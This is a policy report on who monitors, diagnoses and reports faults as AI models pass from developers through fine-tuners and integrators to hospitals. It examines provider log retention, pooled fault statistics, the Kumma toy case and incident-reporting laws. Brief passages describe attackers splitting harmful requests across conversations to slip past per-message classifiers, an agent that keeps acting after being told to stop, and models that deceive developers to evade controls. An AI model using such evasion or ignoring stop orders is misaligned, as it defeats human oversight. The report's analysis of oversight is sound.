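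Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes four principles for dividing duties along the chain: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. By the first three, B should clearly test its own fine-tuning, because it decides what goes into the training, is best placed to foresee the effects and earns money from the result. B's capability is more doubtful, because a small firm may not know how to test a model for anything except medicine. A could help by giving fine-tuners a standard set of safety questions along with the model, and Williams and colleagues include something similar in their voluntary guidance for developers.

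## Who watches the model in use

Tests are unlikely to catch a rare fault. If the summariser drops an allergy from one set of notes in 20,000, a tester who checks 500 summaries has about a 2.5% chance of seeing it. Someone therefore has to keep checking for faults after doctors start using the product. To do this well, a company needs to see the prompts that go into the model and the answers that come out, from enough customers to tell a recurring fault from a one-off. It also needs the power to act on the faults it finds.

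Which company can watch the model in use depends on how integrator C gets it. If C uses A's model without fine-tuner B's changes, C can send its prompts to A's own service, rent the model from a cloud host, or run downloaded weights.

### Calling the developer directly

When C uses A's own service, every prompt and answer passes through A's computers, and A decides what to keep. By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" on customers who build on its models. The logs can include prompts, answers and the output of classifiers, which are programs that label text as harmful or harmless. OpenAI deletes the logs within 30 days unless it needs them longer to comply with the law or protect someone from harm.

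How long Anthropic keeps conversations depends on the model. *API and data retention* states that the company does not keep them by default for most models, although an earlier Anthropic help page, *How long do you store my organization's data*, gave deletion within 30 days as the standard. The exceptions are its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which it calls "Covered Models". Since 9 June 2026, it has kept all prompts and answers from these models for 30 days. It may keep a conversation with any model for up to two years if its automated systems flag it.

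Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that by default no employee can read stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and every access is recorded in a log that they can't alter.

On this route the developer can compare customers, and it can intervene quickly by refusing requests, suspending an account or replacing the model for everyone. But it mainly looks for misuse. OpenAI keeps its logs to enforce its usage policies, and Anthropic wants to catch things like hacking and extortion. This monitoring doesn't flag a summary that leaves out the patient's allergy, because the doctor who receives it has broken no policy.

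A could in principle look for such faults too. The prompt contains the patient's notes and the answer contains the summary, so a program could check the summary against the notes. It would still miss some cases, because if C's software had already cut the oldest pages to make the file fit, for example, A would never receive the line about the allergy.

### Renting the model from a cloud host

A cloud host usually takes over monitoring how a model is used, and the developer may see none of that activity. These arrangements differ between hosts, and sometimes between models on the same host.

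Most models on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, currently need no human review. If a model allows zero retention, as Claude Opus 4.8 does, Amazon stores nothing, whatever setting the customer has chosen. But according to AWS's *Data retention*, customers who use the Fable models must let Amazon keep their prompts and answers for up to 30 days and let its staff review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Bedrock rejects requests to use these models from customers who haven't agreed. Amazon does not pass the content to Anthropic.

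When Fable 5 came out in June, AWS told customers to choose a setting that let it share their data with the model's developer. The analyst firm Securosis complained that Amazon and Anthropic gave different answers about where the data would be stored. Amazon has since replaced the setting and says it now shares nothing, so a hospital that asked in June who might read its prompts would need to ask again.

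Microsoft sells OpenAI's models as its own service on its Azure cloud and states that OpenAI can't see customers' prompts or answers. Microsoft's software looks for signs of repeated abuse and may select a sample of a customer's traffic for review, first by AI models and then by Microsoft employees if necessary. The company can slow or suspend a customer's access. Its documentation doesn't specify a storage period in days, but a reply on Microsoft Q&A (2025), the company's public question forum, put it at up to 30 days.

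Anthropic, rather than Microsoft, monitors the use of Claude on the same cloud. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that Anthropic operates the service, even when the model runs on Microsoft's computers, and is responsible for reviewing content its safety systems flag. If C uses a GPT model and a Claude model through one Azure account, Microsoft monitors its use of GPT and Anthropic monitors its use of Claude. Amazon and Google each offer two versions of Claude, one in which the cloud company handles the data and one in which Anthropic does.

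Google rents out AI models through its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* sets out separate rules for several groups of models. For most of its own models, Google may log prompts that look suspicious and keep them for up to 90 days, but customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. For Claude Fable, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's main GPT models, it logs every prompt and answer and keeps them for up to 30 days. Google employees may read flagged prompts, and Google can cut off a customer that doesn't deal with the problem.

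Google also tells customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that they must share this data with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true, since Anthropic's software could analyse the logs there. But it is hard to tell from the two statements which employees of which company can open a file, and a hospital's privacy officer would want to know that.

C can keep its own logs on these clouds, but it has to turn them on. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes Bedrock's log, which is off by default and stores records in the customer's own account. It covers only one of the two addresses to which customers can send requests, so a company that uses only the other could turn logging on and still record nothing. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes a similar log, also off by default.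 Anthropic advises its Azure customers to keep at least the last 30 days of activity. Most victims of the Exchange Online intrusion lacked the log that exposed it, and C could also lack the records it needs after a fault if nobody has turned logging on.

### Running downloaded weights

If C downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, C holds all the prompts and answers and decides how long to keep them. The developer receives none of this data, and it can't compare customers, withdraw the model or block a particular use.

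Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* reports on a workshop that the non-profit held with the software platform GitHub in April 2024. It notes that people can run many open models on fairly cheap hardware, where nobody may be monitoring them directly. But it observes that a service which runs open models for its customers can monitor use much as an application developer can. Monitoring therefore depends more on who runs the model than on whether its weights are public. Hosts may not use this ability, however. By default, for example, Google Cloud does not log prompts to the open models it hosts.

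The table compares the routes for a customer with no special agreement. C can also keep its own logs on every route.

| Route | Who holds prompts and answers | For how long | Who can compare customers | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own service | OpenAI | Up to 30 days | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's own service | Anthropic | 30 days for Fable and Mythos; up to two years if flagged | Anthropic | Anthropic |
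| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon, for models that require it | Up to 30 days for Fable; nothing for many other models | Amazon | Amazon |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft, for samples that look like abuse | No period in the documentation | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Google's platform | Google | Up to 90 days for suspicious prompts to Gemini; up to 30 days for Fable, Mythos and the main GPT models | Google, and Anthropic where customers share data | Google |
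| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the model | As long as it likes | Nobody, unless one company runs the model for several customers | Whoever runs the model |

### Privacy against oversight

Many business customers don't want anyone to keep their prompts. Under a zero-retention agreement, the developer or host processes a prompt, returns the answer and stores neither. Classifiers can still examine each request as it arrives, and Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results. OpenAI still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, so that staff can review and report them. But nobody can review past conversations or compare a request with earlier ones.

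Anthropic says it requires data retention on its strongest models because some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping the model answers one. Or the attacker may split the work across conversations. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question could come from an ordinary engineer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that attackers sometimes use a customer's stolen credentials, and that this is hard to spot without knowing how that customer normally behaves.

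OpenAI agrees in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks appear only across several interactions. These include a danger from the model itself, an AI agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. Microsoft lets some customers opt out of human review but warns that its abuse detection may then be less accurate.

The customers' objections are just as serious. Some work under rules that don't let a reviewer at an AI company see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Others would have to notify all their own customers and change contracts before a new company could store their data. Hospital D's patients agreed to tell their doctors about their illnesses, and they have probably never heard of company A. Keeping a month of their notes on A's servers would also give thieves another place to steal them from. Even Microsoft limited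 its employees' use of Fable 5 in June while its lawyers studied the 30-day rule, according to press accounts summarised in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

A hospital may not need zero retention, however. Anthropic directs American customers with health data to an arrangement named after HIPAA, the US health privacy law. This arrangement relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs instead of immediate deletion. OpenAI lets customers who have signed its healthcare agreement process patient data under some arrangements that store it. Both companies have an interest in reassuring hospitals. Anthropic's arrangement also does not cover every way of accessing its models. It is not available on Claude Platform on AWS, for instance, and Anthropic refers Bedrock customers to Amazon's rules.

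It is difficult to say how much storing logs improves safety. Anthropic reports "substantial evidence of attempted misuse", but in these announcements neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says how many attacks were found in stored logs that checks on single requests had missed. The examples are still convincing, because checking one message at a time cannot reveal an attack made up of many individually innocent messages.

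OpenAI and Anthropic have now both designed systems that look for patterns across a customer's prompts and answers while leaving the data under the customer's control. OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. It keeps the data on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the activity, which it can use to decide whether to act. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's approach, but Anthropic then announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers. It analyses logs in the customer's own cloud storage and sends warnings to the customer's staff.

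Sending the warning to the customer works well when a thief is using the customer's account, but badly when the customer is misusing the model. In the second case, OpenAI's limited signal is an advantage. To catch an attacker who spreads the work over several companies' accounts, the software would have to compare different customers' stored data, and neither company explains in its announcement whether it can.

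Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases from autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that, until then, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. For these customers, Anthropic has temporarily given up the comparison it had said it needed. This concession to established businesses is reasonable for a few months but would be a poor permanent arrangement.

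OpenAI also makes customers who choose zero retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. If C signs such an agreement, it has to watch for misuse by doctors at every hospital it supplies, and it can see only its own traffic. To do that, C has to keep logs that OpenAI no longer keeps, and the hospitals may not want C to have them either.

### A fault that appears once in 20,000 conversations

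A calculation shows how much comparing customers matters for ordinary faults. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 deployers use the same model, each has 2,000 conversations a month, and a particular fault appears at random once in 20,000 conversations.

A single deployer should expect λ = 2,000 / 20,000 = 0.1 cases a month. For rare, independent events, the chance of seeing exactly k cases is approximately

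P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

The chance of none is therefore about 90.5%, and the chance of exactly one is about 9%. One case probably won't lead to an investigation, because a doctor who notices it will correct the summary and move on. Two similar cases might. The chance of two or more is

1 − e^(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%. All 200 deployers together have 400,000 conversations a month and should expect 20 cases.

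| Who is counting | Conversations | Expected cases | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deployer, one month | 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| One deployer, one year | 24,000 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 40 deployers, one month | 80,000 | 4 | 91% |
| 200 deployers, one month | 400,000 | 20 | Over 99.99% |

In a typical month, about 181 of the 200 deployers would see nothing wrong, 18 would see one odd case, and one would see two or more. Nearly all of them would honestly report that the product works well, even though the fault had happened 20 times across the group.

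Pooling also shows when a fault gets worse. If a new model version doubled the rate, the pooled count would rise from about 20 a month to about 40, far outside the normal variation of four or five either way. One deployer's expected count would rise from 0.1 a month to 0.2, too small a change to notice.

But doctors won't notice or report every case. If they report one in ten, the pool gets about two reports a month and has a 98% chance of getting at least two within three months. A deployer on its own would wait nearly 17 years, on average, for its second report.

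The calculation assumes that the fault is equally likely everywhere, but real faults often depend on the setting. A hospital that scans old handwritten notes might see dozens of omissions while others see none. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine. With improved models and tools, Claude did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A developer that watched only its own office would have thought the problem largely solved. Each pooled report should therefore record which deployer it came from, since an average over 200 hospitals could hide one where the product fails badly.

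### Who could combine the reports

Only a party that can combine reports from many deployers can see a fault this rare. A, the developer, can do this for conversations that pass through its own service, but the same model may also be running on two or three clouds. There, Amazon, Microsoft or Google can usually pool the traffic instead, each for its own customers. Dividing the deployers does limited harm, since even a pool of 40 would probably see the fault within a month. The bigger problem is that hosts keep no records for many models, and they review the records they do keep to find abuse. Google promises to use its logs of other companies' advanced models only for that purpose, so it could hardly search them for missing allergies without changing its terms.

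When the weights are downloaded, no company higher up the chain can pool reports from the hospitals. C can pool them if it runs the model for all its hospitals, but if each hospital runs its own copy, nobody can unless the hospitals agree to send their reports to one place.

On every route, C is best placed to collect reports of faults in the summariser. It knows what a good summary should contain, has a contract with each hospital, and can change the instructions or the software that cuts long files. The hospitals would have to let C see their logs, or at least send it their doctors' complaints. But C would not know that A's model also drops details from insurance claims and police files in other companies' products. To detect a fault in the model itself, A needs reports from many integrators like C. If B has fine-tuned the model, B needs those reports too, because its fine-tuning may have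 caused the fault.

These reports don't need to include patients' notes. The model version, the kind of fault and the number of cases would be enough to show a pattern, and C could then write artificial notes that reproduce it. Privacy therefore conflicts less with oversight of ordinary faults than with oversight of deliberate attacks, because attackers try to disguise what they do and someone may have to read the raw conversations to find it. But someone has to ask for the reports, and OpenAI's terms for zero-retention customers mention reporting only where the law requires it.

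If no company collects reports of problems, people outside the supply chain may be the first to see a pattern, as they were with a talking toy bear they found to be unsafe. Agents will make problems harder to spot. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps between what model developers, system builders and deployers each know. An agent may also make a mistake at step 20 of 30, which a record of its final answer may not reveal.

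### Claude in the Maven system

Maven, an AI-enabled military system made by the software company Palantir, shows how little a developer may know about its model's use. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

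Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In the hospital example's terms, Anthropic was the model developer, Palantir the integrator and the Pentagon the deployer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

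The cause of the strike is not settled. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

None of this establishes whether Claude helped select the school. Outdated intelligence can mislead software that works as its makers intended, and it can also mislead an officer who uses no AI. "Over-reliance on AI" could mean that a program gave a wrong answer, or that people skipped checks they should have made regardless of what the program told them.

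Amodei's answer matters for monitoring whichever explanation is right. Taken at face value, his statement means that at least three months after the war began, the head of the company that trained the model could not say whether it had played any part in the deaths of about 120 children. A chief executive may know less than the company's engineers, and secrecy may limit what either can learn. To find out, an investigator would need to know whether Maven used Claude for that target, what information Claude received, what it produced, and what the person who approved the strike saw. If such records exist, the Pentagon and perhaps Palantir are the most likely to have them.

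The arrangements that businesses use would help only partly. If logs were kept for 30 days, those from the first day of the war would have been deleted by the end of March unless someone had preserved them. An army also has stronger reasons than a hospital to keep its prompts from a supplier, since they could reveal its targets and sources. Software that analyses the logs inside the customer's systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic now offer, could in principle preserve the evidence without showing it to the developer. But if the software sent its warnings only to the Pentagon, the Pentagon would decide whether to tell anyone else.

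The human who makes the final decision is supposed to be the safeguard. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many people may have worked in parallel, so we can't infer how long anyone spent on a single target. In Tempe, Uber also relied on a person to catch its system's mistakes, and did little to make sure she could. The Pentagon's inquiry could establish whether the person who approved the Minab strike had the time and information to check the target.

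## Who acts when something goes wrong

Suppose the summariser leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, a doctor at hospital D prescribes the drug, and the patient ends up in intensive care. No single company in the hospital chain has both the knowledge and the power to handle the whole response.

| Step | Who has the information | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | D, which has the patient, the notes and the summary | D; also C, if hospitals send it their complaints |
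| Diagnose the cause | C has the prompt, B its training data, A the history of its model | Mainly C, by rerunning the case |
| Contain the harm | D knows which patients are at risk, C which hospitals use the feature | D in its own wards, C at every hospital it supplies, A for everyone using its service |
| Notify others | D knows the patients, C the hospitals, B the integrators, A its direct customers | Each company, but only towards those it knows |
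| Repair the fault | Whoever made the faulty part, once it has the diagnosis | The same company, though C can often work around a fault in the model |

D will usually notice first, but only if a doctor suspects the summary instead of assuming that a colleague forgot to record the allergy. Integrator C is then best placed to look for the cause, provided it has kept the exact prompt. It can rerun the case and change one part at a time:

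- C sends the whole file, without letting its own software cut the oldest pages. If the allergy now appears in the summary, the cutting caused the omission.
- If the allergy is still missing, C sends the same prompt to developer A's original model. If that model mentions the allergy, the likely cause is fine-tuner B's training.
- If both models omit it, C changes its instructions, for instance by dropping the half-page limit. If that makes no difference, the likely cause is A's model.

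One rerun proves little, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If it omits the allergy in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n runs in a row all include it is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5%, C has about a 36% chance of seeing no omission in 20 runs, and needs about 60 runs to bring that chance below 5%. C can't rerun the version that made the mistake if A has retired it. Two parts may also have caused the fault together.

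Patients need protection before C has finished. D can switch the summariser off within minutes, but only in its own wards. A could stop every product that uses the model through its service, including many that work well. It makes sense to start with the company lowest in the chain that can protect everyone at risk, and to move up if the diagnosis shows that the fault lies higher.

C can often repair the product without changing the model, for example by copying allergies directly from the structured part of the patient's record. This protects C's hospitals quickly. But if C tells nobody, A and B never learn that the model drops allergies, and other integrators' products keep the fault.

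### The Kumma bear

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer organisation, took the first of these steps, which the industry had not taken. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes its tests of three talking toys, including Kumma, a $99 teddy bear sold by FoloToy, a toymaker based in Singapore. Kumma talked to children using an AI model on the internet.

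Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose another company's model on a web page. With GPT-4o, the bear told researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes advising them to ask an adult. With Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match.

The worst results came in longer conversations, which lasted from ten minutes to an hour. Using GPT-4o, Kumma discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up new ones that the researchers had not mentioned. The researchers were adults who deliberately raised the subject, and they thought a child was unlikely to ask in the same way. When they asked about mature topics early in a conversation, Kumma tended to give a little information and then change the subject, so a toymaker that tested only short conversations could easily have missed how bad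 the problem was.

OpenAI and FoloToy could both have done something about it. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Landymore reports in *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* that OpenAI told PIRG it offers customers tools for detecting harmful content, but FoloToy said it used its own moderation system instead. The other two toys in the test had stronger safeguards, and at least one seemed to rely partly on OpenAI's technology. PIRG couldn't establish which models those toys used, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a toymaker's own work makes a large difference.

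PIRG published its findings on 13 November. The next day OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, and FoloToy, which had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, stopped selling all its products, as Futurism reported. FoloToy said publicly that it had carried out an internal audit, strengthened its filters and sent out new safety rules through its cloud system. It gave no test results and did not name the model it would use from then on.

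On Monday 24 November, FoloToy announced that it was gradually restoring sales of the bear after "a full week of rigorous review", a period that PIRG's R.J. Cross thought was "on the short side", according to Landymore in *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market*. Three days later, FoloToy was saying on its website that Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance (Malay Mail, 2025).

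It is still unclear which model the bear uses. In December Landymore reported that it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* summarises a March 2026 report in which PIRG returned to the question. FoloToy was still claiming to offer GPT-5.1, while OpenAI said that the company's access remained revoked. PIRG noted that FoloToy's claim might be false. FoloToy might also have opened an account under another name, or be using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which it could run without an account. OpenAI did not explain the contradiction, and a parent has no way to find out which model is in the toy.

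The bear's behaviour is better documented. Harding (2025), in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, reported that when PIRG retested Kumma in December 2025, the bear no longer explained how to light matches or talked about sexual practices. It also did well in PIRG's tests a year after the original report. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reported that Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

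### What a suspension achieves when there is another supplier

Kumma needed an internet connection to talk, so OpenAI's suspension of access to GPT-4o also protected children who already owned the bear, which a halt in sales could not do. But FoloToy had already connected Kumma to other companies' models, and the instructions for lighting a match had come from one of them. OpenAI could therefore stop only part of the problem, and FoloToy already had a substitute for GPT-4o when the suspension began.

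The suspension may still have pushed FoloToy to take its review seriously. Kumma improved, and the improvement lasted. But FoloToy also faced very bad publicity, strengthened its filters and apparently changed its model, so it is impossible to tell how much the suspension contributed.

A developer has to identify a customer before it can suspend it, and OpenAI may have been unable to do so with the maker of another toy. In December 2025 PIRG reported that the Smart AI Bunny, which the Chinese company Alilo sells for children as young as three, also discussed sexual practices. Alilo advertised the rabbit as using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. But OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no activity from Alilo's internet domain. It was investigating whether Alilo was using its models anyway. If Alilo's advertising was accurate, it may have been getting the model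 through a reseller or an account in another name.

Alilo promised a "rigorous and detailed review", but in PIRG's 2026 tests Alilo's rabbit again gave sexually explicit answers, and it told researchers where to find bleach and knives. PIRG concluded that whatever Alilo had done was not enough. Two toys are too few to prove much, but whether the toymaker fixed its product seems to have mattered more than which model it used.

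A shop can act when neither the developer nor the toymaker does. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for children under 16 until independent tests show that the toys are safe. They also asked the shops to warn families who had already bought one and to offer refunds. A large online retailer is well placed to send these warnings because, unlike a model developer, it has the buyers' addresses. Amazon replied that sellers must comply with the law, and eBay replied that it continually evaluates its policies. In the statements quoted by Daily Voice, neither company committed to suspending sales. The groups can't easily turn to the government because, according to PIRG's 2025 report, virtually all recalls are voluntary.

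### Asking customers what they are building

A suspension would be harder to evade if developers knew more about their customers. For its March 2026 report, PIRG signed up as a customer of several AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what PIRG planned to build and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then used three of the companies' platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes.

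The companies' rules on children also differ. OpenAI lets toymakers use its models but makes them responsible for keeping minors safe. Google forbids developers from using its AI in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini models. Some of those claims may be false, as Alilo's may be, but a company that never asks its customers what they are making will struggle to check.

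Asking isn't enough, because a dishonest customer can lie. PIRG also tested only how companies admit customers, and OpenAI says it runs classifiers to protect minors on its service. But an honest toymaker's answer would let the developer test the toy, require particular filters, or at least know whom to contact when a fault appears. A developer that knew its model was used in hospital products could do the same for C.

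### Two models that disappeared on a Friday

Cutting off access can also hurt customers who have done nothing wrong. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic publicly launched Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or letting any foreign national use them. The order included foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

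The department acted after another company claimed it could bypass the models' safeguards, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order*. The government did not publish its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes, so outsiders couldn't judge how serious the weakness was.

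SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not easily separate its users by nationality. Anthropic therefore switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans the restriction did not cover. Its other models kept working, according to *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026) from The Standing, a website that tracks government actions.

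In late June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 back to some "trusted" American organisations (Aaj News, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The department then withdrew the controls altogether, saying it had evaluated the risk of the models being diverted to others (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026), ending a 19-day interruption.

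The order probably did limited damage, because few customers could have built a finished product on Fable 5 in three days, and any that had could return to an older model. The same order a year after launch would have been much more disruptive.

Suppose C built the summariser on a model that is withdrawn on a Friday evening. The summaries stop, and doctors on the weekend shift have to read forty pages of notes per patient. If D has reduced its staff because the summaries save time, the doctors may miss allergies that the summariser would have caught. C can switch to an older model, but it hasn't tested that model with its current instructions. If B has fine-tuned the withdrawn model, it has to start again with a different one. These problems are the same whether a government ordered the withdrawal or A decided on it after finding a dangerous fault.

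A developer can give months of notice before retiring an old model, but it can't wait that long to withdraw a dangerous one. C and D therefore have to prepare for a sudden withdrawal. C could keep a second model tested and ready, though it would have to test everything twice. D could practise working without the summariser, as hospitals already do for computer failures. A could help by cutting off as few customers as it safely can.

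That last option depends on knowing who the users are. Anthropic had to disconnect everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign nationals, but it could reopen Mythos 5 early to organisations that it and the government could identify. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need controls on users' nationality. For C, that could mean asking D for its doctors' citizenship, which many hospitals would be reluctant to disclose. Checking which companies use a model is much less intrusive and would be enough for most safety problems.

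### Who must report an incident

Recent laws in the EU, California and New York require AI companies to report certain incidents to the authorities. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems. A voluntary code of practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, adds deadlines to Article 55 for developers that sign it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most powerful models.

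| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| Code of practice | A developer that has signed it | The same | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
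| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious incidents |
| SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
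| RAISE Act | Large developer of frontier models | New York State | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |

The rules start at different times. Article 55 has applied since August 2025. Article 73 will have little practical effect until the rules for high-risk systems begin, in December 2027 at the earliest. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to SB 53.

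They also cover very different events. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One badly injured patient is therefore enough. The word "indirectly" matters, because the summariser never prescribes anything itself.

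California's law is about catastrophes and loss of control. It covers developers that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times as many as A used in the earlier calculation about fine-tuning. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, through means such as weapons or cyberattacks
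- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A missing allergy is none of these, even if the patient dies.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act would rarely cover an injury from the summariser, although the European rules look better suited to the hospital. If the summariser is a medical device, injuries fall under the EU's separate medical device rules, and Article 73 requires a report only for breaches of fundamental rights. If C sells it as an office tool and it isn't high-risk for some other reason, Article 73 doesn't apply.

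The medical device rules also cover incidents that might have led to serious harm, while the AI Act's definition requires actual harm. Under the medical device rules, C may therefore have to report an omission that an alert doctor caught in time. Nobody has to report near misses with an ordinary office tool, even though they can alert a company to a problem before it causes harm.

| What happens | Who has the facts | Who must report under these rules |
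|---|---|---|
| A doctor notices a missing allergy before prescribing | D | C, possibly, if the summariser is a medical device; otherwise nobody |
| A patient is seriously injured, and the summariser is a medical device | D knows about the injury, C and B about the product | C, under the medical device rules |
| A patient is seriously injured, and the summariser is an office tool | D | Only A, if its model has systemic risk |
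| B finds that its fine-tuning weakened the model's safeguards, but nobody has been harmed | B | Nobody |
| Thieves copy A's weights, but no injury is known | A | A, within five days, if the model has systemic risk and A has signed the code |

In the third case, only A has a duty to report, and it is the company furthest from the patient. The code's deadlines begin when A becomes aware that its model was involved, and A may not even know that C exists. To address this, developers should, under the code, look for incidents in sources such as news reports and research papers, and tell other companies and users how to report incidents to them. That would help if D knew that the summariser used A's model, but D may know only C's name.

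For high-risk systems, the Act does more to move information up from the hospital. Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities and any importer or distributor. The reporting deadline in Article 73 runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. On a strict reading, C could lose most of its 15 days if a hospital is slow to report the incident to it. C can send an incomplete report first and add details later, which is sensible when it still has to find out whether the summary caused the injury.

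C must also investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule protects only the evidence that C controls. If A replaces the model in the meantime, C can no longer rerun the case, and A has broken no rule because nobody has told it about the incident.

None of these rules expressly requires C to warn A or B. Under Article 73, the national authority must notify the Commission, which oversees the developers of general-purpose models, but the warning may still not reach the company that can repair the model. American car law addresses this more directly by requiring a carmaker that reports a defective part to name its supplier.

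B may have caused the fault, but it counts as neither the provider of a new model nor the seller of the finished product. So B doesn't have to report what it finds to anyone unless its contract with C requires it.

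## Why companies leave safety work to one another

Fine-tuner B could test the model's safeguards before and after fine-tuning it, but the test costs money, a bad result would delay the sale, and no regulator is likely to ask for it. Integrator C might run the test, or developer A might have left enough safety margin. B's best choice therefore depends partly on what it expects the others to do.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) treats these choices as a game between two companies, a developer that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In the hospital chain, the specialist could be B or C. The paper finds that a weak safety rule that applies only to the specialist can make the finished product less safe.

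### A game between two companies

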